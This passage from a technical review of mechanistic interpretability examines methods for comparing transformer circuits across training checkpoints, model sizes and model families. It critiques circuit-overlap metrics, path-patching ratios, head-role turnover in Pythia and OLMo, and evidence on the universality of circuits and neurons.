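| S-inhibition | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Name-mover | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Copy-suppression | 10.6 | 10.2 |

The circuits share two heads out of eight, so the node similarity is 0.25. Suppose that in each circuit the duplicate-token and induction heads feed the S-inhibition head, which feeds the name-mover, and that the name-mover and copy-suppression heads feed the output. The circuits then share only one edge out of nine, a similarity of 0.11. But each circuit has a head for each of the five roles, so the similarity between the sets of roles is 1. A researcher who looked only at node or edge overlap might conclude that training had replaced the circuit.

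Jaccard scores from models of different sizes are also hard to compare. If two circuits each contain a random fraction *f* of a model's edges, their expected similarity is about *f*/(2 − *f*), which is 0.18 for circuits with 30% of the edges and 0.015 for circuits with 3%. Circuits tend to take up a smaller share of larger models, so the same score is stronger evidence of similarity in those models. A difference in circuit size also limits the score, so a circuit of 50 edges that lies entirely inside one of 100 edges scores only 0.5.

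Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap between circuits predicts that they work the same way. They took circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and ran each on the other tasks. Node overlap correlated with faithfulness on the other task at 0.86, but most of that correlation came from pairs at the extremes. The circuits for naming a capital's country and an object's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.20 on categories. One reason is that the category circuit was much larger. Another is that Jaccard similarity counts every edge equally, although a few edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, are often crucial.

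Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, keeps the estimated effect of every edge instead of choosing a cut-off for which edges belong in the circuit. He calls the result a soft circuit, and compares two soft circuits by the correlation between their rankings of the edges. He applied this to one model, Gemma 2 2B, on 64 types of addition problem that differed in the number of digits in each operand. The soft circuits fell into about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number. Reversing the order of the operands changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases, which fits the idea that the model handles the two orders differently.

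The five groups still depend on a threshold. Sun grouped soft circuits with a correlation of at least 0.6, and at 0.4 there was only one group. The ranking also covers more than 79,000 edges, most of which hardly matter. Hanna and colleagues found that comparing rankings over all edges can mislead. EAP's full ranking was closer than EAP-IG's to the ranking from real patching, but EAP-IG was better on the few most important edges and produced more faithful circuits. Sun's method also needs the same edges in both circuits, so it works between checkpoints but not between model sizes.

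### Testing the links between roles

Two models can have heads in the same roles but connect them differently. Both might have S-inhibition heads and name-mover heads, for example, while the name-movers depend on the S-inhibition heads in only one of them. Path patching can test for this link. A researcher:

1. runs the model on a clean sentence and saves its activations;
2. calculates the input the name-mover heads would receive if the S-inhibition heads were ablated;
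3. gives that altered input to the name-mover heads only, and measures how far the logit difference falls.

Tigges and colleagues divide this fall by the fall they get from ablating everything that feeds the name-mover heads. With invented numbers, if ablating all the inputs lowers the logit difference by 2.0 and ablating only the S-inhibition heads' contribution lowers it by 1.2, the link accounts for 60%. Because the ratio is defined by the heads' roles, they can calculate it for models of any size and for every checkpoint at which those roles exist. But the ratio doesn't show when both effects weaken equally. If both halve between two checkpoints, it stays at 60%, so a study of a fading failure would also need the raw effects.

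Parameter transplantation is a more direct test, but it works only between checkpoints of one architecture. The researcher copies a component's weights from one checkpoint into another and runs the model again. If an early checkpoint makes an error that a later one does not, and copying one head's later weights into the early model removes the error, the change in that head was sufficient to fix it. Researchers have used this test on a failure that faded during Pythia's training. Weights cannot be transplanted between the 410M and 1.4B models, despite their identical layouts, because the larger model's token vectors have 2,048 numbers instead of 1,024.

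A negative result is harder to interpret. The transplanted head developed alongside other components at its own checkpoint, and their outputs may be different in the new model. The head could fail there because its inputs are wrong, even if it caused the change in behaviour.

### Different circuits for one mechanism

All these comparisons are easier if each model has one circuit per task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is the case by extracting 75 circuits with ACDC for a single copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractor words and then the first five words again. The correct next word is the target.

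They drew the words from four bands by how common they were in Pythia's training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. For each of five models, from 70M to 1.4B, they extracted three circuits per condition, each from a fresh sample of words. The rule is the same for rare and common words, and every model except the 70M one got at least 92.9% of prompts right in every band.

| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Share of edges found in all five conditions | Circuit accuracy kept by those edges alone |
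|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 74% | 71% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 51% | 67% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 36% | 53% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 39% | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 27% | 14% |

The same-band column shows that most of the difference between circuits for rare and common words is noise. Without that column, larger models would seem to have more specialised circuits for these words. In the 1.4B model, two circuits for the same band have a similarity of only 0.385, and changing the band lowers this by just 0.019. A similarity of 0.38 between circuits from two checkpoints of that model would therefore be no evidence that training had changed anything.

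The circuits also worked about equally well on each other's data. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a circuit on a new sample of words from its own band, its accuracy was between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original. In every model above 70M, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the performance missing from the strict core (the edges found in all five). The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. Because this test does not depend on ACDC, it is some of the strongest evidence that the mechanism is shared.

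Another of their tests is less convincing. They took edges from one band's circuit that were outside the strict core and added them to the core. In the 1.4B model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 on the others. Across the five models, 81% to 97% of the benefit carried over to the other bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe these edges as unique to one band, but they report elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing, while the gains here equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. The added edges therefore probably included some that several bands share, which would be expected to help the other bands.

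Transfer was also imperfect. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. This explanation is plausible. On a second task, matching verbs to subjects, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Circuits for that task again transferred well between bands, keeping 94% to 99% of the benefit.

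### Could the method have missed a real difference?

Failing to find specialised circuits is informative only if the method can detect them when they exist. To check that theirs could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. The first token of each prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt, as in the main task, or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged the copying and left the memorised answers intact, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse.

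ACDC separated the two mechanisms in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average similarity of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This control shows that the method can detect different mechanisms when they use different kinds of component in a very small model, but not that it would detect two mechanisms competing inside a pretrained model. Such competition is the more likely situation in a failure such as Memo Trap, where a memorised proverb competes with an instruction.

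The study could also have missed small effects. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. When it added edges to the core, the study did find an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. It attributes this advantage to the way it corrupted activations, because the advantage disappeared when activations were set to zero instead. But zeroing also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little to measure. With average activations, the advantage was not statistically significant, but the estimates for the three largest models were larger than before, at 5 to 7 points. A small degree of specialisation remains possible. Specialisation by token position or by feature is also possible, since ACDC made one decision per edge for the whole prompt.

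### How evaluation and pooling distort comparisons

A circuit's apparent accuracy depends heavily on which edges the test leaves intact. In an edge-level test, only the selected edges carry clean activations. In a source-level test, a component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges, including those the search rejected. The strict core's accuracy was higher in the source-level test than in the edge-level test, by 85 percentage points in the 1.4B model and 22 points in the 70M model. A source-level comparison across sizes could therefore make a very incomplete circuit look faithful, and the distortion would be worst in the largest model.

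Bayat Makou and colleagues classify Tigges and colleagues' study of Pythia as source-level. That label fits the study's comparisons of roles and node overlap, which treat each head as a unit. But Tigges and colleagues tested faithfulness by corrupting individual edges, so the 85-point figure does not apply to their 80% threshold.

Pooling models of different sizes can produce correlations that no single model shows. Across all 75 copying circuits, those containing a larger share of their model's edges also had more of their edges in common across conditions, with a correlation of 0.96. Within individual models, the average correlation was 0.01. The pooled correlation arose because the smallest model had high values on both measures and the largest had low ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that 47 of 80 correlations between circuit structure and performance reversed or disappeared within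 models, as did 66 of 80 between structure and internal representations.

Scaling research tries to explain differences between model sizes, so a pooled correlation is not always a mistake. But five models give only five independent points, and the models differ in more than parameter count. With each head counted as a single node, Pythia 160M has 11,467 edges and Pythia 1B has 10,009, and the two behaved similarly in the functional tests despite a sixfold difference in parameters. A trend from 70M to 1.4B might reflect network shape or how well each model does the task.

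### Controls for a comparison

Any comparison requires extracting circuits from the same model repeatedly, to measure how much they differ when nothing has changed. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions per condition, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. Extracting their 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. At that rate, extracting three circuits for each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints at five sizes would take more than 22,000 GPU-hours, which explains why researchers prefer faster methods such as EAP-IG for this work.

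EAP-IG is faster than ACDC, but its circuits were less accurate at the same size. On the copying task, in the models with 160M parameters or more, they recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that EAP-IG keeps the top-scoring edges without checking that they connect, so a greedy search like the one Hanna and colleagues used might narrow the gap. The two methods' circuits had a similarity of only 0.28 to 0.60 even on the same model and data. A researcher who used ACDC on small models and EAP-IG on large ones could therefore mistake the change of method for an effect of scale.

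Researchers should use edge-level tests to support any claim that a circuit is faithful, and transfer tests to support any claim that two circuits are different. To test transfer between checkpoints, they can run the later model with only the earlier circuit's edges intact. This is impossible between models of different sizes because the edges in one have no counterparts in the other. Researchers can instead test transfer within each model, for example by checking whether the circuit for prompts the model gets wrong also works on prompts it gets right, and then compare the results across sizes.

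Task performance has to match as well, or differences in ability will look like differences in mechanism. In the copying study, the 70M model got only 30% to 67% of prompts right, depending on the band, and it was the exception on several measures. For example, its rare-word circuits were smaller than its common-word circuits, while the reverse was true in every other model. Checkpoints make matching easier because a researcher can choose one where a large model was as accurate as a fully trained small one. When a failure grows with scale, researchers cannot match models on the failing task, because the comparison is meant to explain the gap in performance, but they can use a related task, such as answering the same questions without the negation.

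## Do circuits persist, shift or get replaced during training and with size?

Researchers usually find circuits in fully trained models, mostly small ones. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues asked whether such a circuit would still describe the same model after further training, or a larger model from the same suite. They found that individual heads drop out and others take over, but that the steps of the computation stay the same in the one circuit they tested closely. The evidence for this is good from about a tenth of the way through training onwards, but much weaker for the period before that, when the abilities form, and for tasks on which model size makes a difference.

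### Four tasks that small models can learn

Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that other researchers had already traced in other models.

| Task | Prompt | Right answer | Change in the corrupted prompt | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | The second "John" becomes "Mary" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | "Paul" becomes "Mary" | 70 |
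| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number from 33 to 99 | "32" becomes "01" | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | "keys" becomes "key" | 200 |

They scored the first two tasks by logit difference. The other two have several right answers, so they scored those by probability difference, which is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. They note that logit difference may be better at detecting components that work against the right answer, so heads that suppress the right answer may be harder to find on the last two tasks.

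They ran the tasks on models from 70M to 12B parameters, but finding circuits at every checkpoint took so much compute that they did it only for models up to 2.8B. For the 6.9B and 12B models, their results show how behaviour develops but not whether the same circuit produces it.

By the end of training, every model except the 70M one scored about the same on each task, so differences between their circuits are unlikely to come from differences in ability. But this also means there is no scaling trend in final performance on these tasks for the circuits to explain.

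### When abilities and head roles appear

Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens, and beyond a certain size extra parameters did not speed up learning. All models above 70M learned the pronoun task at roughly the same rate, and all models above 160M learned the greater-than task at roughly the same rate. On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models were about as slow as the 160M one. The two largest models trained at the lowest learning rate in the suite, which may have contributed to their slower learning on IOI.

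Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in each circuit with a separate test for each role to find out when the roles appear. Olsson and colleagues had found that induction heads form after roughly 2 to 5 billion training tokens in models of all sizes. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next one, so both must develop before the pair can continue a repeated sequence. In most Pythia models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to do the greater-than task followed immediately. Successor heads appeared around the same time. Name-mover heads appeared at 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved on IOI. Copy-suppression heads developed over the same period, but how quickly and strongly they developed varied more between models.

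Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are responsible for the new abilities. The timing alone is weak evidence, because four kinds of head and several abilities all appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens, a window that contains only three of Pythia's checkpoints. Almost any pairing of a head with an ability would look like a match. Interventions on the circuits later in training provide better evidence, since they show that the same kinds of head matter.

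The similar timing across sizes may come from the data. Tigges and colleagues connect it to the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory that models learn the skills needed most often in the training text first. Because the Pythia models share their training data, each has been trained on a given pattern equally often by the same checkpoint. If so, a suite trained on a different mix of data could develop the same heads at a different time.

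### Heads drop out while performance holds

After the circuits form, the heads in them keep changing. Tigges and colleagues followed individual heads in Pythia 160M through all of training. Head 4.6 (layer 4, head 6) became a name-mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, 5.9, lost that role towards the end of training, just as 11.0 was becoming a stronger successor head. Performance on IOI and greater-than held steady throughout.

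Head 4.6 stayed in the IOI circuit, however. Tigges and colleagues' diagram of the finished circuit lists it as one of three induction heads, while the name-movers are 8.2, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7. An induction head could also pass the test for name-movers, because it too copies tokens. The test calculates what a head would write if it attended entirely to one name, and checks whether that name is among the five tokens whose scores would rise most. It does not check whether the head attends to the right name, so an induction head could pass without ever having selected "Mary" over "John". Head 4.6 may have done both jobs for a while, or it may always have been an induction head, with copying that later weakened. The swap from 5.9 to 11.0 is a clearer example of one head taking over from another.

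It is unclear how performance stays level during such changes. Self-repair, in which other components make up for a missing one, is a plausible explanation. In the 160M model's circuit at the end of training, heads 9.1 and 9.5 lower the score of the right name, but they do so less when researchers ablate the name-movers. That response happens within a single forward pass, and Tigges and colleagues leave open whether a similar process keeps performance level as components change gradually over training.

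They also measured how much whole circuits changed by comparing the nodes at each checkpoint with those at earlier ones, using a moving average of Jaccard similarity that gave more weight to recent checkpoints. Circuits fluctuated more in the 70M and 160M models than in larger ones. Nodes changed at every checkpoint, and the pronoun circuits sometimes changed substantially late in training, but the circuits still gradually became more like the final one. Some of the fluctuation is probably noise, since repeated extractions from one unchanged model can also give different circuits. The drift towards the final circuit is harder to explain as noise.

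### Does the algorithm change too?

When different heads take over during training, the model may still be using the same method, or it may have switched to a new one. Tigges and colleagues tested which of these happens, but only for IOI. They identified the circuit at the end of training, divided it into three steps, and used path patching to measure how much of each step the known head roles account for.

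| Step | Heads that count towards the ratio | Compared with | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the answer | Name-mover, negative name-mover and copy-suppression heads | The direct effect of all heads on the logit difference | Above 70% |
| Directing the name-movers | S-inhibition heads | The effect of all heads on the name-movers | Generally above 50% |
| Detecting the repeated name | Induction and duplicate-token heads | The effect of all heads on the S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

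Because the heads are classified again at each checkpoint, the ratios can separate a change of heads from a change of method. Suppose two name-mover heads have effects of 1.5 and 0.9 on the logit difference, and all unclassified heads together have an effect of 0.6. The first ratio is 2.4 / 3.0, or 80%. If another name-mover head with the same effect replaces the second head, the ratio stays at 80%. If an unclassified head with that effect replaces it, the ratio falls to 50%.

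Tigges and colleagues found no such fall. They calculated the ratios for the 160M model at every checkpoint after its circuit had formed, and for the 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B models at about a third of those checkpoints. In all four models the ratios stayed fairly level until the end of training and did not shift much when individual heads changed roles. Within one model family, then, the same kinds of head seem to contribute most to performance on this task throughout training, even though the individual heads change.

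### What the ratios could miss

The ratios cover less of training than the rest of the study. Tigges and colleagues calculated them only once every role had appeared in the circuit, and their plots begin between 20 and 30 billion tokens, although the name-movers had appeared by 8 billion. A model could have used a different algorithm before the plots begin. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found evidence of an earlier stage that the ratios would not capture. In their study, several Pythia models went through a period of preferring the wrong name, most strongly within the first 3,000 steps, or 6.3 billion tokens.

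A new algorithm could also develop alongside the old one without changing the ratios much. Each ratio is the share of an effect that comes from heads with known roles, and those roles were identified from circuits in finished models. In the example above, a new mechanism in unclassified heads with an effect of 0.4 would lower the first ratio from 80% to 71%, still within the range that Tigges and colleagues report. If the new mechanism also ended by copying a name, it might use the existing name-movers, in which case the first ratio would not fall. The second ratio would fall only if the new mechanism reached the name-movers through heads that fail the test for S-inhibition.

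The ratios also use absolute effects, so a head that pushes the model towards the wrong name counts the same as one that pushes equally hard towards the right name. If a head's effect changed sign during training, the ratio could stay the same. For the first step, Tigges and colleagues include negative name-movers, which their general criteria exclude. This is reasonable for checking that known roles explain most of the activity, but it would not suit a study of a failure, which has to separate helpful heads from harmful ones.

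The numerator and denominator of each ratio count only attention heads, so the ratios would not reflect computation that moved from heads to MLP blocks. The third ratio is the easiest to keep high, because a head needs only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to count towards it. However, Tigges and colleagues checked these heads' attention patterns by hand, which makes it less likely that many were misclassified.

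The choice of tasks is a bigger limit. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks, which small models cannot solve, might allow more algorithms and show different trends. A stable IOI circuit is weak evidence about Memo Trap, where larger models do worse. For the three tasks other than IOI, Tigges and colleagues measured how the circuits' nodes changed but did not run an equivalent test of the algorithm.

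### Differences between sizes

The IOI circuit is similar but not identical across sizes. The larger models' circuits include duplicate-token heads, but the 160M model's does not, and that model seems to detect the repeated name with induction heads alone. Whether this counts as a different algorithm depends on how finely one describes it. Both versions detect the repeated name and steer the name-mover heads away from it, but because they detect it differently, they might fail on different prompts.

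A more important difference is how copy-suppression heads affect performance on IOI. They hurt it in GPT-2 small, but Tigges and colleagues find that they help overall in Pythia, because both names already have high scores and the heads mainly push down the repeated one. In the 160M model's circuit at the end of training, copy-suppression head 8.9 helps and 9.5 hurts. Checking only whether both models have copy-suppression heads would miss this difference.

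Circuits also tend to contain more nodes in larger models. The correlation between model size and average node count was 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. Tigges and colleagues interpret this as several heads sharing a role that fewer heads perform in a small model. They may be right, but the correlations are weak evidence. To reach p < 0.05, a correlation must exceed 0.88 with five models or 0.81 with six, so only the greater-than correlation is significant. The averages also cover all checkpoints, including early ones at which the circuits mean little, and the IOI comparison includes the 70M model, which never learns the task. Larger models also have far more heads to choose from.

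Within a single model, circuit size followed no clear pattern over training. It stayed level in some cases and fluctuated widely in others.

### A circuit that shrinks and changes route

Counting whole heads and MLP blocks can hide changes inside them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies subject-verb agreement at the level of single neurons, the units inside an MLP block, in Pythia 1B and ten separate training runs of the 410M model. The prompts put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The key to the cabinet". A model gets credit only if it prefers "is" there and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

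The models learned this quickly. At step 512, none got even 2% of the pairs right, because they always preferred the singular verb. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the 410M runs was 96.9%. Yao and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of neurons at the subject that controls the choice of verb. They ranked the neurons by estimated effect and applied two tests to the top of the list:

- Necessity: replace the neurons' activations with their averages, and measure how much of the preference for the right verb disappears.
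- Sufficiency: replace them with their activations from the sentence with the other subject, and measure how far the preference moves towards the other verb.

Circuit size is the number of neurons needed to score at least 50% on both. In most runs this number fell during training and levelled off around the halfway point, long after the model had learned the task. The decline was uneven. In Pythia 1B, which has about 131,000 MLP neurons, the estimate was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Yao and colleagues tested only set sizes that are powers of two and interpolated between them, so small differences mean little. The neurons were more stable than these counts suggest. All 21 from step 18,000 were already in the set at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the final set.

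The heads that carry information about the subject to the verb changed more. In Pythia 1B, two heads did this early in training and a third did it by the end. Some of the neurons stayed relevant throughout, but their effect came to depend on the new head. The task still requires recording whether the subject is singular or plural, carrying that information forward, and choosing the verb, but a different head does the carrying by the end of training. This agrees with Tigges and colleagues' account of IOI. The heads also shifted in many of the ten 410M runs, so the change in the 1B model is unlikely to be a fluke.

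However, median accuracy fell from 96.9% at step 2,000 to 91.7% at the end of training in the 410M runs, and from 99.0% to 94.8% in Pythia 1B. The average preference for the right verb stayed about the same or grew slightly. The errors at the end came from sentences in which the intervening noun differs in number from the subject, such as "The key to the cabinets". Yao and colleagues call this decline somewhat mysterious. It could be a side effect of the new route, but they would need to test the old and new heads on those sentences to find out.

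### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

In all these examples, something else took over a job the model already did. A head can also switch from one kind of job to another, which may or may not change the model's algorithm. To show that a head has switched, researchers have to score it for both jobs at several checkpoints. Showing that the algorithm has changed also requires intervening on the model at those checkpoints and finding that its answers depend on different mechanisms.

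Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, provide strong evidence of the first and partial evidence of the second. They studied few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, such as a list of words and their opposites. Either induction heads or function-vector heads might be responsible. A function-vector head produces an activation that represents the task, and adding this activation to the model can make it do the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

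They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the share of its attention that goes to the correct earlier token when a sequence of 50 random tokens repeats. For the function-vector score:

1. Average the head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task.
2. Shuffle the answers in those examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Insert the average output into the run on the shuffled prompt, and measure how much the score of the right answer rises.

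Across seven Pythia models and eight checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many of the heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for the fall in a head's induction score. In the first, induction is a stepping stone that the head stops using once it has learned the more effective function-vector method. In the second, the head performs several functions at once, and its induction score falls because its attention is spread more widely. The first explanation does not easily explain function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second suggests that heads combining both mechanisms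 would matter most, yet ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still does substantial damage. Neither finding settles whether an individual head stopped performing induction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training, which would at least test whether function-vector heads need them to develop.

Yin and Steinhardt's evidence on the model's algorithm comes from ablations in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap in behaviour, so ablating the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. To separate their effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random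 heads, while ablating the function-vector heads caused a large drop. In the 70M model, ablating either kind of head had similar effects.

This is the best evidence so far that the mechanism behind an ability can depend on model size, but it does not show a smooth trend. Function-vector scores were very low at 70M and highest at 1B and 1.4B, the two Pythia models whose heads are unusually wide for their parameter count. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that head width could be the reason. The 2% cut-off also selects only one head of each kind at 70M but about 20 at 6.9B, so sparing the top function-vector heads is a much cruder control in the smallest model.

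Which heads matter more also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. The older and newer results are therefore compatible, because induction heads help a model use a long text and function-vector heads help it infer a task from examples.

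The evidence that models change algorithms during training is incomplete. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve when induction heads appear, well before function-vector heads are strong, which suggests that the models first rely on something other than function-vector heads. But the ablations Yin and Steinhardt report are on fully trained models. Repeating them at an earlier checkpoint, such as step 5,000, would show whether early few-shot learning depends on induction heads.

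### Factual recall in OLMo-7B

Evidence from outside Pythia also points to continual turnover. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the recall of 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada, through 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads. They traced each predicted token back through the network, kept the components whose contribution passed a threshold, and sorted the heads by where they contributed. The last column of the table gives the probability that a head keeps its role until the next snapshot, usually about 21 billion tokens later. The counts for the entity role and for inactive heads were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

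| Role | Where the head contributes | Heads at 20 billion tokens | Heads in the final model | Keeps its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Throughout the sentence | 94 | 233 | 0.95 |
| Entity | Mainly at the subject and answer | 0 | 13 | 0.45 |
| Relation-answer | At the answers for one type of fact | 8 | 78 | 0.72 |
| Fact-answer | At the answer to a particular fact | 11 | 99 | 0.48 |
| Inactive | Nowhere above the threshold | 911 | 601 | 0.96 |

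Attention heads that contribute broadly appear first and mostly stay. More specialised heads appear later and change often, even after the model has learned the facts. The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about places by 104 billion tokens and on names of people, such as authors and film directors, by 293 billion. MLP blocks changed less than heads. Hakimi and colleagues note that this may be partly because each block combines thousands of neurons, and partly because they set a higher threshold for MLP blocks.

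Some of the turnover among specialised heads may come from how the roles are defined. A head can qualify for the fact-answer role based on a single fact, so a small change in its contribution to one answer can move it across the threshold. Of the heads with this role, 29% became inactive by the next snapshot, as would be expected if many were close to the threshold. Hakimi and colleagues found that reasonable changes to the threshold did not alter the overall trends, but individual heads could still be switching in and out of the role because of small changes near it.

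They also report that the fact-answer heads in the last intermediate snapshot have a similarity of only 0.2 to those in the final model. That snapshot comes at 838 billion tokens and the final model at 2,731 billion, so the comparison spans more than two thirds of the training run. The low similarity is therefore not evidence that the heads were still changing rapidly at the end of training.

These roles describe where a head contributes, and for which facts, but not what it computes. A head that moves from "relation-answer" to "general" might be doing the same thing in more places. Hakimi and colleagues did not ablate or patch the heads, because doing so across 40 snapshots of a model this large would have taken too much compute. Their results show which parts of the network are involved in recalling facts at each stage, but not whether the model changes how it recalls them. They also could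 not run the same analysis on Pythia, because their tracing method does not work on models that compute attention and MLP outputs in parallel. Path patching at a few OLMo snapshots before and after a large change in roles would be a way to test for a new algorithm with less compute.

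## How far does circuit similarity extend beyond one model family?

The IOI circuit has much the same roles in every Pythia model that Tigges and colleagues examined closely. But those models were trained on the same text in the same order, use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and have almost the same architecture. Any of these could explain the agreement, so a suite trained on different text, for example, might solve IOI in another way. To apply a finding from Pythia to language models in general, researchers need to compare models that differ in some of these conditions.

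### Versions of the universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained networks learn similar features and circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as one of three speculative claims. The other two were that features are the basic units of a network and that weights connect them into circuits. If universality holds, researchers could build a catalog of circuits and use it to look up the parts of each new model. Otherwise, months of manual work on one model's circuit may reveal little about the next model, and researchers would do better to build automated tools.

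In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish the first four versions in the table and test a form of the fifth.

| Version | What recurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The outputs | Both models complete the IOI sentence with "Mary" |
| Features | The information in the activations | Both represent a token's position in the text |
| Roles | Components with the same specialised job | Both have successor heads |
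| Algorithm | The steps that lead to the answer | Both detect the repeated name, then steer attention away from it |
| Location | The depth at which a job happens | Both copy the name in late layers |

Evidence for one version of universality is not evidence for the others, and each can be partly true. *What, Where, and How* (2026) criticises earlier research for mostly treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. In the code models it studies, the ranking of how much different languages share is the same across models, but the amount varies.

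### One algorithm, several solutions

Very small networks provide the clearest case of two versions coming apart. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members. One of their groups works like a clock with 113 hours. Given *a* and *b*, the network has to output *a* + *b*, starting again from 0 after 112. It gives each candidate answer *c* a score of roughly

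score(*c*) = Σ *wₖ* cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), summed over a few frequencies *k*

where *wₖ* is the weight on each frequency. Every cosine is at its highest when *c* is the right answer, so any frequency will do. Using several frequencies increases the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

Other groups need matrices instead of cosines, but the algorithm is the same. Chughtai and colleagues found it in networks of two architectures trained on seven groups, with four random seeds for each combination. (A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters.) The networks varied in which sets of matrices they used. For the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects, they trained 50 networks that differed only in their seeds. The networks most often used two of the six available sets, but some used more. The choice of sets differed between networks, and one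 set never appeared in any of them.

They call this weak universality, meaning that the possible solutions come from one predictable family, but which of them a given network learns is partly arbitrary. Strong universality, in which every network learns the same features and circuits, did not hold even among networks with the same data and architecture. A small and a large model could therefore learn different features for reasons other than size. The transformers in this study consistently learned fewer sets of matrices than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

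It is hard to say how far this carries over to language, because this task has several solutions that work about equally well, while a language task might have only one good solution or a great many.

### Neurons in different copies of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for individual neurons that recur in five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained on the same data from different seeds. They assumed that changing the seed is the smallest possible change, so the result should give a rough upper limit on what to expect between models that differ in more ways. For each neuron in one copy, they searched the other copies for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. Searching through so many neurons will turn up some high correlations by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

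excess correlation = best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a random mixture of neurons

They averaged this over the other four copies and classified a neuron as universal if the result was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. For example, one activated when the previous token contained a comma. A neuron's best match in another copy also tended to be at a similar depth, which gives some support to the location version of the hypothesis.

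The share of neurons that count as universal depends on an arbitrary threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small at three checkpoints. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through training, the share rose from 4.7% to 5.7% with a threshold of 0.5, and from 9.6% to 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4. More than 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

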